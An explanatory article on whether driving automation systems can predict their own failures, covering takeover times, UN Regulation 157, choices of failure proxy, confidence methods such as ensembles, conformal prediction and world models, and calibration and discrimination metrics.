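# Can a driving automation system tell when it is about to fail?

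## What a driving system's confidence is and what it should predict

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car for a sustained time, whether or not a driver must supervise it. Such systems handle most conditions well but fail in some, so engineers have tried to add a confidence score, a number that the system computes while driving and that should fall when failure becomes more likely. If the score falls early enough, a driver or a backup system has a few seconds to act.

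Suppose a car is keeping its lane on a motorway late in the afternoon, with worn lane markings and the sun low and straight ahead of the camera. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) names worn markings and low contrast among the things that degrade lane perception, and *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) lists frontal light among the reasons driving models fail. The car is still in the middle of its lane, and the dashboard still shows the lane as detected, which Yang and colleagues found can happen in production cars after perception has degraded. The display looks the same as it did ten minutes earlier, but the car is now more likely to drift over the line in the next few seconds, so a useful confidence score would already have dropped.

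### Who watches the road and who steps in

The value of a warning depends on who is there to use it. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018), written for the American road safety agency, summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering association. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time, even while the car handles both steering and speed, and is the fallback, the person who takes over when the system cannot go on. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take control when the car signals. A Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions and a Level 5 car does it under all conditions, so neither can rely on a human to take over.

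In a Level 2 car, a falling confidence score adds to what an attentive driver can already see. In a Level 3 car, it may be the only thing that prompts the driver to look back at the road. In a Level 4 car, the warning has to go to another part of the system, which must bring the car to a safe stop.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its manufacturer declares it fit, typically including kinds of road, speeds and weather. For example, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The driver can activate such a system only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. The system's speed limit is 130 km/h, and the weather and the road must allow it to operate. If one of the activation conditions stops holding, the system must normally prompt the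 driver at once to take over.

A car can check much of that list with a map and a speedometer. The limits of its competence are different from the limits of the domain, and much harder to locate. The car in the low sun is on a permitted road at a permitted speed, but it may still be about to lose the lane. Conversely, a quiet country road with no central barrier lies outside the domain, but the same car might follow it for an hour without trouble. The regulation names missing lane markings and bad weather as events that may call for a takeover. It also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, which assumes an ability the system may not have.

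### Three claims that often travel together

A developer who says a car can predict its own failures may mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The score may be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 10% of the moments given a 10% chance of failure end in failure. It may *discriminate*, meaning that it ranks the moments before failures as riskier than the moments that pass safely. It may also do this *early enough* for somebody to act. The number of seconds between the score and the failure it should predict is called the prediction horizon.

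A system can be well calibrated without ranking moments correctly by risk, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one in a thousand ten-second stretches of driving ends in failure. A system that puts the risk at 0.1% at every moment is perfectly calibrated over the whole drive, but it can never warn anyone because its estimate never changes. If another system gives correct probabilities and ranks every moment correctly, dividing all its probabilities by ten leaves the ranking the same but makes each one a tenth of what it should be.

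The second error hardly matters for a simple alarm, because an engineer can move the threshold, but it matters a good deal when the system must weigh the risk of driving on against the risk of a sudden handover. If a handover causes one unit of harm and prevents a failure that would cause 200, the system should hand over once the chance of failure exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. If its score understates the risk tenfold, it will drive on until the real chance reaches 5%.

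A good score doesn't show how far ahead a model can predict. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, fitted a model to real trips in which an assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead. The model ranked the moments just before the assistance disengaged above other moments fairly well, scoring 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it predicted only a quarter of a second ahead. Wang and Zhou wanted to explain takeovers and did not present the model as a warning device, but a reader who saw the score without the time horizon could mistake the model for a working failure predictor.

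### How early is early enough

The best-studied quantity here is takeover time, the interval between a takeover request or a critical event and the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. It was 2.14 seconds at Level 2, 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above, and 3.61 seconds when drivers were holding a phone or another device.

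The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. Takeover time therefore reflects drivers' willingness to hurry as well as their ability. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and results from real cars can be quite different. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. They also stress that the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers. A system that allows only enough time for the average driver will fail these slower drivers, who most need the warning.

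A conflict also takes time to resolve after the driver touches the brake. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. They measured time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve.

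A fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher accelerations, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Part of this correlation may arise because drivers with little time both react faster and have less room to recover. Either way, drivers need more warning than the time it takes them to start moving their hands.

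In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time between the request to take over and the point where the system reaches its limit ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is the usual figure, though several of the researchers they cite think it is too short. A request can also come too early, because a driver who gets one long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

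Under the United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping cars, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request began before it may begin to stop by itself. It must make the warning more insistent no later than four seconds after the request began. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

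For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if the driver does not take over. The automatic stop should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and at that limit braking from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds. If the car holds its speed until braking begins, it needs about 19 seconds and 520 metres from the request to standstill at 130 km/h, and about 14 seconds and 200 metres at 60 km/h.

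Worn markings in low sun are an unplanned event, for which the regulation requires a takeover request only *upon detection*. The ten-second rule therefore covers what the car does after it detects a problem and doesn't guarantee that it will detect the problem early. A car that requests a takeover only when it loses the lane must still steer for up to ten seconds with whatever perception it has left. This is safe only if the confidence score falls about ten seconds before the system stops being able to drive competently, or if the system keeps enough capability in reserve to keep steering for that long. Hecker and colleagues trained their failure predictor to look at most two seconds ahead, which is less than the average takeover time at Level 3.

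The ten-second rule looks stable for now. It is in the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023, and it does not appear in the summaries of the four later supplements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The regulation has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed fifth supplement, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from Regulation 157.

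### Choosing what counts as a failure

All of this depends on being able to tell afterwards whether the score was right. Competence can't be measured directly, because it concerns what the system would do over the next few seconds, and we observe at most one outcome for each moment. If a car with a 10% chance of leaving its lane stays in it, the safe outcome does not show that the risk was zero. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no agreed second-by-second answer even to whether a camera can detect the lane markings, because this varies with wear, contrast, light, weather and the camera itself.

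Researchers therefore pick an observable event to stand in for failure. Four are common, and each of them misleads in some cases.

One is departure from human driving. Hecker and colleagues compared the steering angle and speed that their model proposed with what a human driver did on the same stretch of road. They marked an instant *t* as a failure, *g*(*t*) = 1, if either difference reached a set threshold:

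|human angle − model angle| ≥ *T*ₐ  or  |human speed − model speed| ≥ *T*ₛ

A scene counted as hazardous if *g* equalled 1 at any sample from the present to two seconds ahead, and as safe otherwise. The comparison with the human driver can record a failure when the human and the model choose different paths that are both safe. For example, this model received video, past speeds and past steering angles but no route, so it might go straight at a junction where the human turned off.

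Takeovers look more promising because a driver presumably has a reason to take over, but that reason is often unrelated to the system's competence. Of the 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou gathered from 364 drivers, about 60% were for turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and signs. A score trained with every takeover counted as a failure would mostly predict junctions. Sorting the takeovers by hand helps but is also imperfect. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed with them 79% of the time.

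A camera can measure lane departure, but counting every departure as a failure would penalise the system for driving well. The United Nations regulation expressly permits a suitably equipped car to cross the line on purpose, for instance to open a corridor for an ambulance or to get round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane.

That leaves collisions, which nobody would dismiss as a matter of taste. Yet a competent system can be in one. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires the car to avoid it only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision exceeds

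*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h) that comes to about 1.2 seconds. If the other driver leaves only 0.8 seconds, the regulation accepts that the car may not be able to avoid the crash. Collisions also miss a great deal of bad driving, because a car that wanders across an empty lane hits nothing.

The meaning of a confidence score depends on the event and the time window it predicts. If a score of 10% is calibrated to the chance of a takeover in the next ten seconds, it is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a collision in the next two.

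The choice of event also depends on the kind of test. In an *open-loop* test, like the one Hecker and colleagues used, researchers run the system on recorded driving, and its output does not move the car. If their model steered a few degrees too far to the left, the next video frame still came from where the human had driven, so the error could neither grow into a lane departure nor correct itself. In a *closed-loop* test, the system's output moves the car, so small errors can build up or fade as they would on the road. The system can cause a lane departure or a collision only in a closed-loop test.

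Takeovers on public roads provide closed-loop evidence only until the driver steps in. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their recordings cannot show how a conflict would have developed had the assistance stayed on. The driver may have prevented a crash, or may have braked a second before the car would have done so itself.

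## How confidence is computed from a driving model

A driving model normally outputs a steering angle, a speed or a planned path, without a probability that the car will leave its lane in the next few seconds. To estimate that probability, engineers can use probabilities inside the model, compare several versions of it, check whether the camera image resembles the training images, train a second network on the driving model's mistakes, or simulate the next few seconds. They can also add conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches an error rate to almost any score. Most of these methods measure something related to the chance of failure, not the chance itself, and each misses some failures.

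### Probabilities the model already produces

A network that chooses among fixed options, such as going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping, first computes a raw score *z* for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. It requires almost no extra computation at run time because the network already produces the probabilities. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline for detecting errors, though overconfidence limits its reliability.

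Softmax compares the options only with one another. Raw scores of 6, 1, 1 and 0 give the first option a probability of 98%, whether the image shows a clear road or glare that produces the same scores. No option stands for "unlike anything in the training data". Training makes this worse, because it keeps pushing the probability of the right answer closer to one, even on examples the network already gets right.

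A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, which engineers choose using held-out data. Dividing by two turns the 98% into 82% and doesn't change which option ranks first. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) cites a driving prediction model whose expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.043 to 0.038 with temperature scaling. But the same divisor applies in glare and in clear weather, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident mainly in glare.

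Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, may stay just as confident when poor images make them less accurate. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, on driving questions, using clean images and images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions. On one set of questions about street scenes, Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, answered 42.1% correctly with clean images and 29.5% with glare. Its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare.

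Better calibration did not bring better separation of errors from correct answers. On questions from French driving theory tests, a model fine-tuned for driving had the lowest calibration error of the five models, 13.5 points, but an AUROC of 0.49. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison is loose because Mammen and colleagues computed AUROC from a separate score that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. The models were also answering questions rather than steering.

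Engineers can prompt such a model to rate its own confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which vision-language models reasoned about an image and then rated their confidence in what they saw and in their logic, each from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of the reasoning and measured how much the ratings changed. One model's visual confidence ratings barely changed in roughly 64–73% of cases, compared with 70–79% for a version with extra calibration training. The ratings therefore depend only weakly on the reasoning they are supposed to assess.

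Vision-language-action models produce movements as a sequence of tokens, each with its own probability, so engineers can compute confidence more directly. Most research on these confidence scores concerns robots. *SCALE* (2026) argues that a good score must combine the spread of probability over all possible actions with how strongly the model favors its first choice. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe their paper, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, as the first calibration study of these models. They propose averaging confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and rescaling it separately for each component of the action. In a car, separate rescaling would allow different corrections for steering and braking.

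### Disagreement between models

Many driving models don't output probabilities. DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that researchers often use for lane keeping, can turn a camera image into a single steering angle. To get a confidence score from a model like this, engineers can produce several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) describes two ways to compute confidence from a driving model. For a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of the network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and run all of them on every image. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons and normally operates only during training. If it stays on while the car drives, repeated passes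 over the same image give slightly different answers.

In both cases, the car can steer by the mean of the *N* answers and use their variance as the uncertainty score:

*μ* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ₙ

*σ*² = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₙ − *μ*)²

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8 degrees. The mean is 2.0 degrees and the standard deviation *σ* is 0.14. On another image, they propose 2, −6, 5, 1 and 8 degrees. The mean is again 2.0, so the steering command is the same, but the standard deviation is now 4.7.

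Now suppose that none of the training drives took place in low sun, and that a strip of tar beside the worn lane line shines brighter than the line itself. All five networks learned from the same drives to follow the brightest stripe. They again output 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8 degrees, but the correct angle is −4 degrees. The standard deviation is still 0.14, and the car steers six degrees from the correct angle. An ensemble gives a warning only if its members make different mistakes where training data are missing. Different starting weights make this more likely but don't guarantee it.

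*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the spread of possible paths measures ambiguity rather than collision risk. If half the networks in an ensemble would pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the variance is large even when both paths are safe. The variance is small when all the networks aim for the same gap, even if that gap is too narrow.

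An ensemble can also become confident too late. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a scenario where a car needed 25.55 metres to halt at a stop sign. At that distance, the ensemble's average probability that a sign was there was about 0.05, and the required level was 0.75. Confidence then rose in sudden jumps, and the ensemble members disagreed widely. The disagreement was informative, but a car that waited for confident detection would have braked too late to stop at the sign.

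The time and memory needed to compute confidence depend mainly on the size of the driving model. On a desktop processor, Grewal and colleagues measured 2.5 milliseconds per image for an ensemble of five DAVE-2 networks and 17.7 for fifty. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second. Each of these networks occupies about 4.7 megabytes. Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion parameters, so five copies would need around 100 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Ensembles also require more training. Xiong and colleagues built theirs by retraining part of each planner five times, and they had enough computing power to do this for only two of their four planners.

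With a language model, engineers can sample several answers from a single copy. *LUNA-AD* (2026) does this for driving decisions and chooses the next action by a vote among the answers. Using one copy saves memory, but the computer has to generate a full chain of reasoning for each answer. All the answers also depend on the same training data.

### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

A driving model can be uncertain because the world is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training left something out (epistemic uncertainty). *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) credits Kendall and Gal with this distinction in computer vision. When a car ahead reaches a junction without indicating, no amount of extra training will reveal the driver's intention. But if the model is uncertain in low sun because its training included too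 little of it, engineers can collect drives in those conditions and retrain.

An ensemble that outputs probabilities allows an estimate of each kind. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, did this for a model that predicts whether another road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. The calculation uses entropy, *H*, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. For *K* networks with predictions *P*ₖ:

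total uncertainty = *H*[(1/*K*) Σ *P*ₖ]

noise = (1/*K*) Σ *H*[*P*ₖ]

lack of knowledge = total uncertainty − noise

The last quantity is also called mutual information. For example, four networks might each assign probabilities to two options, straight and left. If every network gives each option 50%, the total is 1 bit, the noise is 1 bit and the lack of knowledge is zero. If two networks are certain of straight and two are certain of left, the averaged prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but the noise is zero and the lack of knowledge is 1 bit.

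Shao and colleagues found that the second part alone detected wrong predictions less well than total entropy or the plain maximum probability, even though it is the part meant to reflect the model's own deficiencies. This is probably because many wrong predictions come from situations that are ambiguous for anyone. A car needs to be careful in those situations too. The formula also doesn't measure everything its name suggests. The five networks that follow the tar strip lack knowledge in the ordinary sense, but the formula would put their lack of knowledge near zero because they agree.

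The quantity is still useful for finding difficult situations. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran five dropout passes through a small driving network in simulated traffic. They scored uncertainty by adding the mutual information of the network's actions to the spread in its estimates of how well the drive would go. The simulated cars with the highest scores failed 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest. The score is used only in training, to make some cars create situations that raise other cars' scores. The finished network makes a single pass per decision and produces no confidence score while driving.

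### Images unlike the training images

Another approach estimates how familiar the camera image is, without using the driving model. SelfOracle, a monitor that Grewal and colleagues used for comparison, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (two, in the version they ran) and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train the autoencoder on normal driving. The score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, which should be small for familiar scenes and large for unfamiliar ones.

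The monitor then needs an alarm threshold, and it has to get one without any examples of failure. Engineers record the scores during normal driving, divide the recording into short windows and keep the highest score in each. They fit a Gamma distribution to these values, a skewed curve for positive numbers with one parameter for shape and one for scale. They then pick a level *γ*, such as 0.99, and set the threshold *τ* so that

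P(score > *τ*) = 1 − *γ*

The same method works for the variance of an ensemble. With one-second windows, a level of 0.99 implies about 36 false alarms per hour of normal driving. A level of 0.99999, the strictest that Grewal and colleagues tried, implies about one every 28 hours. The threshold at that level can be much higher than any score in a short recording, so the accuracy of the implied rate depends on whether the Gamma curve has the right shape where there are no data.

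SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image. Its main weakness is that the score does not depend on what the driving network does with the image. A badly trained driving network can leave the road in ordinary sunshine while the autoencoder rebuilds every image well. An unfamiliar building beside the road can also raise the score without affecting the steering. Worn lane markings are especially hard to detect because they cover so few pixels that losing them barely changes the average error. A related monitor, ThirdEye, ties its score to the driving network by using attribution maps, which mark the parts of the image that most influenced the network, but computing the maps took about 105 times as long as running an ensemble.

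Engineers can also measure novelty inside the driving model by checking whether its internal representation of the scene is unusual. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two models. For LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes, unusual representations tended to accompany larger map errors (AUROC 0.729, where 0.5 is chance). For VAD, which plans a path, failure meant a collision or an average distance of more than two metres from the human driver's path. Novelty predicted these failures at or near chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 on image features and 0.526 on the model's bird's-eye view of the scene. How well novelty predicts failure therefore seems to depend on the task.

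### A second network trained on the first one's errors

If past failures are on record, a second network can learn to predict them directly. Developers run the finished driving model on recorded drives and mark each moment as a failure or a success. They then train the second network to predict that mark from the information available at the time.

Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. A driving model makes unusually few errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on those errors would predict too few on new roads.

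A newer version uses the penalties that engineers already compute while training a planner. UniAD and VAD are end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a path, and they are trained with a penalty for paths that come too close to other road users. Xiong and colleagues froze four such planners and trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether that penalty would be above zero, which here means that another road user came within one metre of the car. The fuller version of RiskMonitor receives the planner's internal description of its own path and of each nearby road user, plus the predicted distances between them at each future step. It gives extra weight to the most dangerous road user, because a collision with any one of them is enough to make the path unsafe.

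Only 7–8% of the test samples counted as collisions. The training data was similarly imbalanced, so Xiong and colleagues split the safe samples into groups, paired each group with all the collisions, trained one monitor per pair and averaged the results. On recorded drives with UniAD, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.82 for an ensemble and 0.64 for dropout. Unlike Hecker and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues trained the monitor on the same scenes as the planners, so its training examples may understate how often the planners fail on other scenes. Neither the monitor nor the planners had seen the test scenes.

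A monitor may gain little from access to a planner's internals. Advani and colleagues trained one monitor on 512 internal values from VAD and another on 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. In predicting when the planned path would deviate from the human path by more than two metres on average, the first reached an AUROC of 0.868 and the second 0.924. Combining them brought no clear improvement. The second monitor had an advantage because the planned path partly defines this kind of failure, but it also did better at predicting contact with the edge of the road, which depends on a map it did not have.

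In the same audit, a monitor that received only the driving command scored 0.795 at identifying paths that ended up more than 10 degrees off the human driver's heading. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the monitor could score highly just by distinguishing turns from straight roads. A warning based on it would come on at every bend and be of little use to the driver. On strongly curved paths alone, where most of these errors happen, every monitor was close to guessing.

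These monitors need little computation because each is a small network that uses numbers the planner has already produced. But they depend heavily on the failures in their training data. If no recorded failure involved a bright tar strip, there is little reason to expect the score to rise when one appears. A software update can also change which situations the driving model handles badly, so engineers would need to collect new errors and retrain the monitor.

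### An error rate that holds on average

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a guarantee about future ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. For a steering model, it would go as follows:

1. Set aside *n* recorded moments that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute the error *s*ᵢ = |human angle − model angle|.
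3. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*, such as 10%.
4. Sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest as *q*, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. While driving, report the model's angle plus or minus *q*.

With 99 recorded moments and a 10% miss rate, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees and the model outputs 2 degrees, the interval runs from −1 to 5 degrees. Such intervals are guaranteed to contain the human driver's angle at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the network works, and the extra computation at run time is one addition and one subtraction.

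It does require *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new moment in with the recorded ones would not change the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

In this basic form, the interval is six degrees wide on every image, so its width can't warn of anything. Engineers can make the width vary by dividing each error by an uncertainty score, such as the ensemble's standard deviation, and then multiplying *q* by the current score while driving. Any weakness in the score then affects the interval. If *q* is 3, the five networks that follow the tar strip produce an interval of 2 ± 0.42 degrees, far from the correct −4.

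This is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to the average over all driving. Suppose 90% of driving takes place in good light, where the intervals are right 95% of the time, and 10% in low sun, where they are right 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but when a driver is heading into low sun, the chance that the current interval is right is only 45%.

A monitor can also meet its guarantee by classifying most moments as uncertain. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) tested two conformal monitors on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Coverage stayed above the promised 90% throughout, but in one comparison the better monitor certified only 32.6% of moments as safe and left the rest uncertain.

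Driving data can break the exchangeability assumption in several ways, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that overlapping time windows are enough to do so. Each of Hecker and colleagues' labels, for example, covers nine samples over two seconds and shares eight of them with the next label, a quarter of a second later. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) avoids this overlap by drawing each calibration example from a separate run. That makes the examples independent, but even a long drive then supplies only one.

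Conditions can also change between calibration and use. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight but were almost useless for predicting which tasks would lose much coverage. The car's own reactions can cause a shift too. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a car that acts on conformal predictions changes how other road users interact with it, so the calibration data no longer match the traffic.

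One repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions, which requires some knowledge of how conditions have changed. Another adjusts the intervals in response to observed errors. According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), the guarantees for shifting data generally hold only in the long run, or in a weakened form. A long-run guarantee does not ensure that the intervals are reliable when a car first meets low sun.

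### Imagined futures

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes certain actions. It comes closest to computing what a driver or backup system needs to know, because it simulates a plan and estimates whether the plan will end badly.

In the method of Mao and colleagues, an encoder compresses recent camera images into a short list of numbers, a forecaster predicts how those numbers will change, and an evaluator estimates from the forecast whether the car will still be safe. A conformal step then adds a margin of error to the estimated chance of safety. Like other conformal guarantees, this margin applies only to the average over a group of similar predictions. Small errors build up with each forecast step, until the evaluator receives predicted scenes unlike any in its training data.

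*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to choose between plans while driving. Every tenth of a second, the system uses the last 1.6 seconds of observations to predict the next 1.6 seconds under each of 135 candidate plans. For each plan, it estimates the probability that a collision will have occurred by each future step, and subtracts a penalty for that risk from the plan's expected benefits. It then refines the best 16 plans into a new set of candidates and repeats the process once. One graphics processor can run this in real time because the network predicts all 16 future steps in a single pass.

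When such a model is trained on recorded driving, it may learn that braking makes a collision more likely, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. To counter this, Qu and colleagues compare each recorded action sequence with a copy that brakes harder, and penalise the model in training if it rates the copy as riskier. Qu and colleagues also staged failures in a simulator, using partly trained drivers and deliberate mistakes, because ordinary recordings contain few crashes.

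A world model is reliable only for situations its training data cover, and choosing between plans makes its errors more dangerous. Suppose all 135 plans have a true collision probability of 5%, and the model's estimates scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest estimate will be close to zero. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk will therefore tend to pick one whose risk the model has underestimated, even if the model is right on average. Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their planner.

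The 1.6-second forecast can help the car choose a safer plan, but it is shorter than the average takeover time at Level 3. In one of the two simulators that Qu and colleagues used, the system receives an exact overhead map of surrounding traffic, so low sun can't hide a vehicle from it. On a real road, the forecast would have to start from what the sensors detected.

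## How a confidence score is tested when failures are rare

Developers have to compare any confidence score with what happened next. For each moment *i* of a test, let *p*ᵢ be the risk of failure the system reported, so 99% confidence means *p*ᵢ = 0.01. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if a failure followed within the prediction horizon and 0 if it didn't. Some of the measures researchers apply to these numbers come from weather forecasting, where events such as rain are common. A driving failure may happen once in 100 hours, and at that rate a score can do very well on several measures and still be useless as a warning.

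### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if, for every value *q* that the system reports,

P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *q*) = *q*

Models rarely output exactly the same number twice, so *Deep Probability Estimation* (Liu, Kaku and colleagues, 2021) uses a small interval around *q*. In practice, researchers sort the moments into bins by reported risk. For each bin *k*, they compare the average reported risk, *p*ₖ, with the share of moments that ended in failure, *o*ₖ. For example, *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that estimates whether a planned path will lead to a collision. In simulated towns new to the system, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to a collision rate of 24%, so the system overstated the danger.

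The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of moments, *n*ₖ, out of a total of *N*:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide large errors when failures are rare. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that ECE depends on the size of the probabilities. If a system reports a risk of 0.1% and 1% of the moments end in failure, it understates the risk tenfold, but its ECE is only 0.009. ECE also usually groups predictions into bins of equal width. With ten bins, every risk below 10% falls into the first one, where overstated and understated risks can cancel out.

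Bins that each contain the same number of moments separate small risks better. Researchers can also divide the number of failures the system predicted by the number that occurred, which gives 0.1 in Lane's example and makes the tenfold error obvious. *TCE* (2023) reports that several models had a small ECE on a data set of web pages with very few positive examples, although a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none was well calibrated.

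When failures are rare, the calibration itself can also be worse. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reports simulations in which a classifier's probabilities became more inflated as one of the two classes became rarer.

### Measuring discrimination

To compute AUROC, researchers pair every moment before a failure with every safe moment and count the pairs in which the first has the higher reported risk. With *n*₁ moments before failures and *n*₀ safe ones,

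AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × ties) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

Only the order of the reported risks affects the result.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, responds to errors in both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the reported risk and the outcome, so lower is better:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out how to split it into three parts. If *ō* is the overall failure rate and each group *k* contains the moments with the same reported risk, then

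*B* = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²

uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures calibration error, so it should be low. Resolution is high when the system separates moments with different failure rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common failures are.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 moments end in failure. System A reports a risk of 10% every time. System B reports 40% at 200 moments, 80 of which end in failure, and 2.5% at the other 800, 20 of which end in failure. System C picks out the same 200 moments as B but reports a risk of 4% for them and 0.25% for the rest.

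| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0675 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.0263 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0938 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

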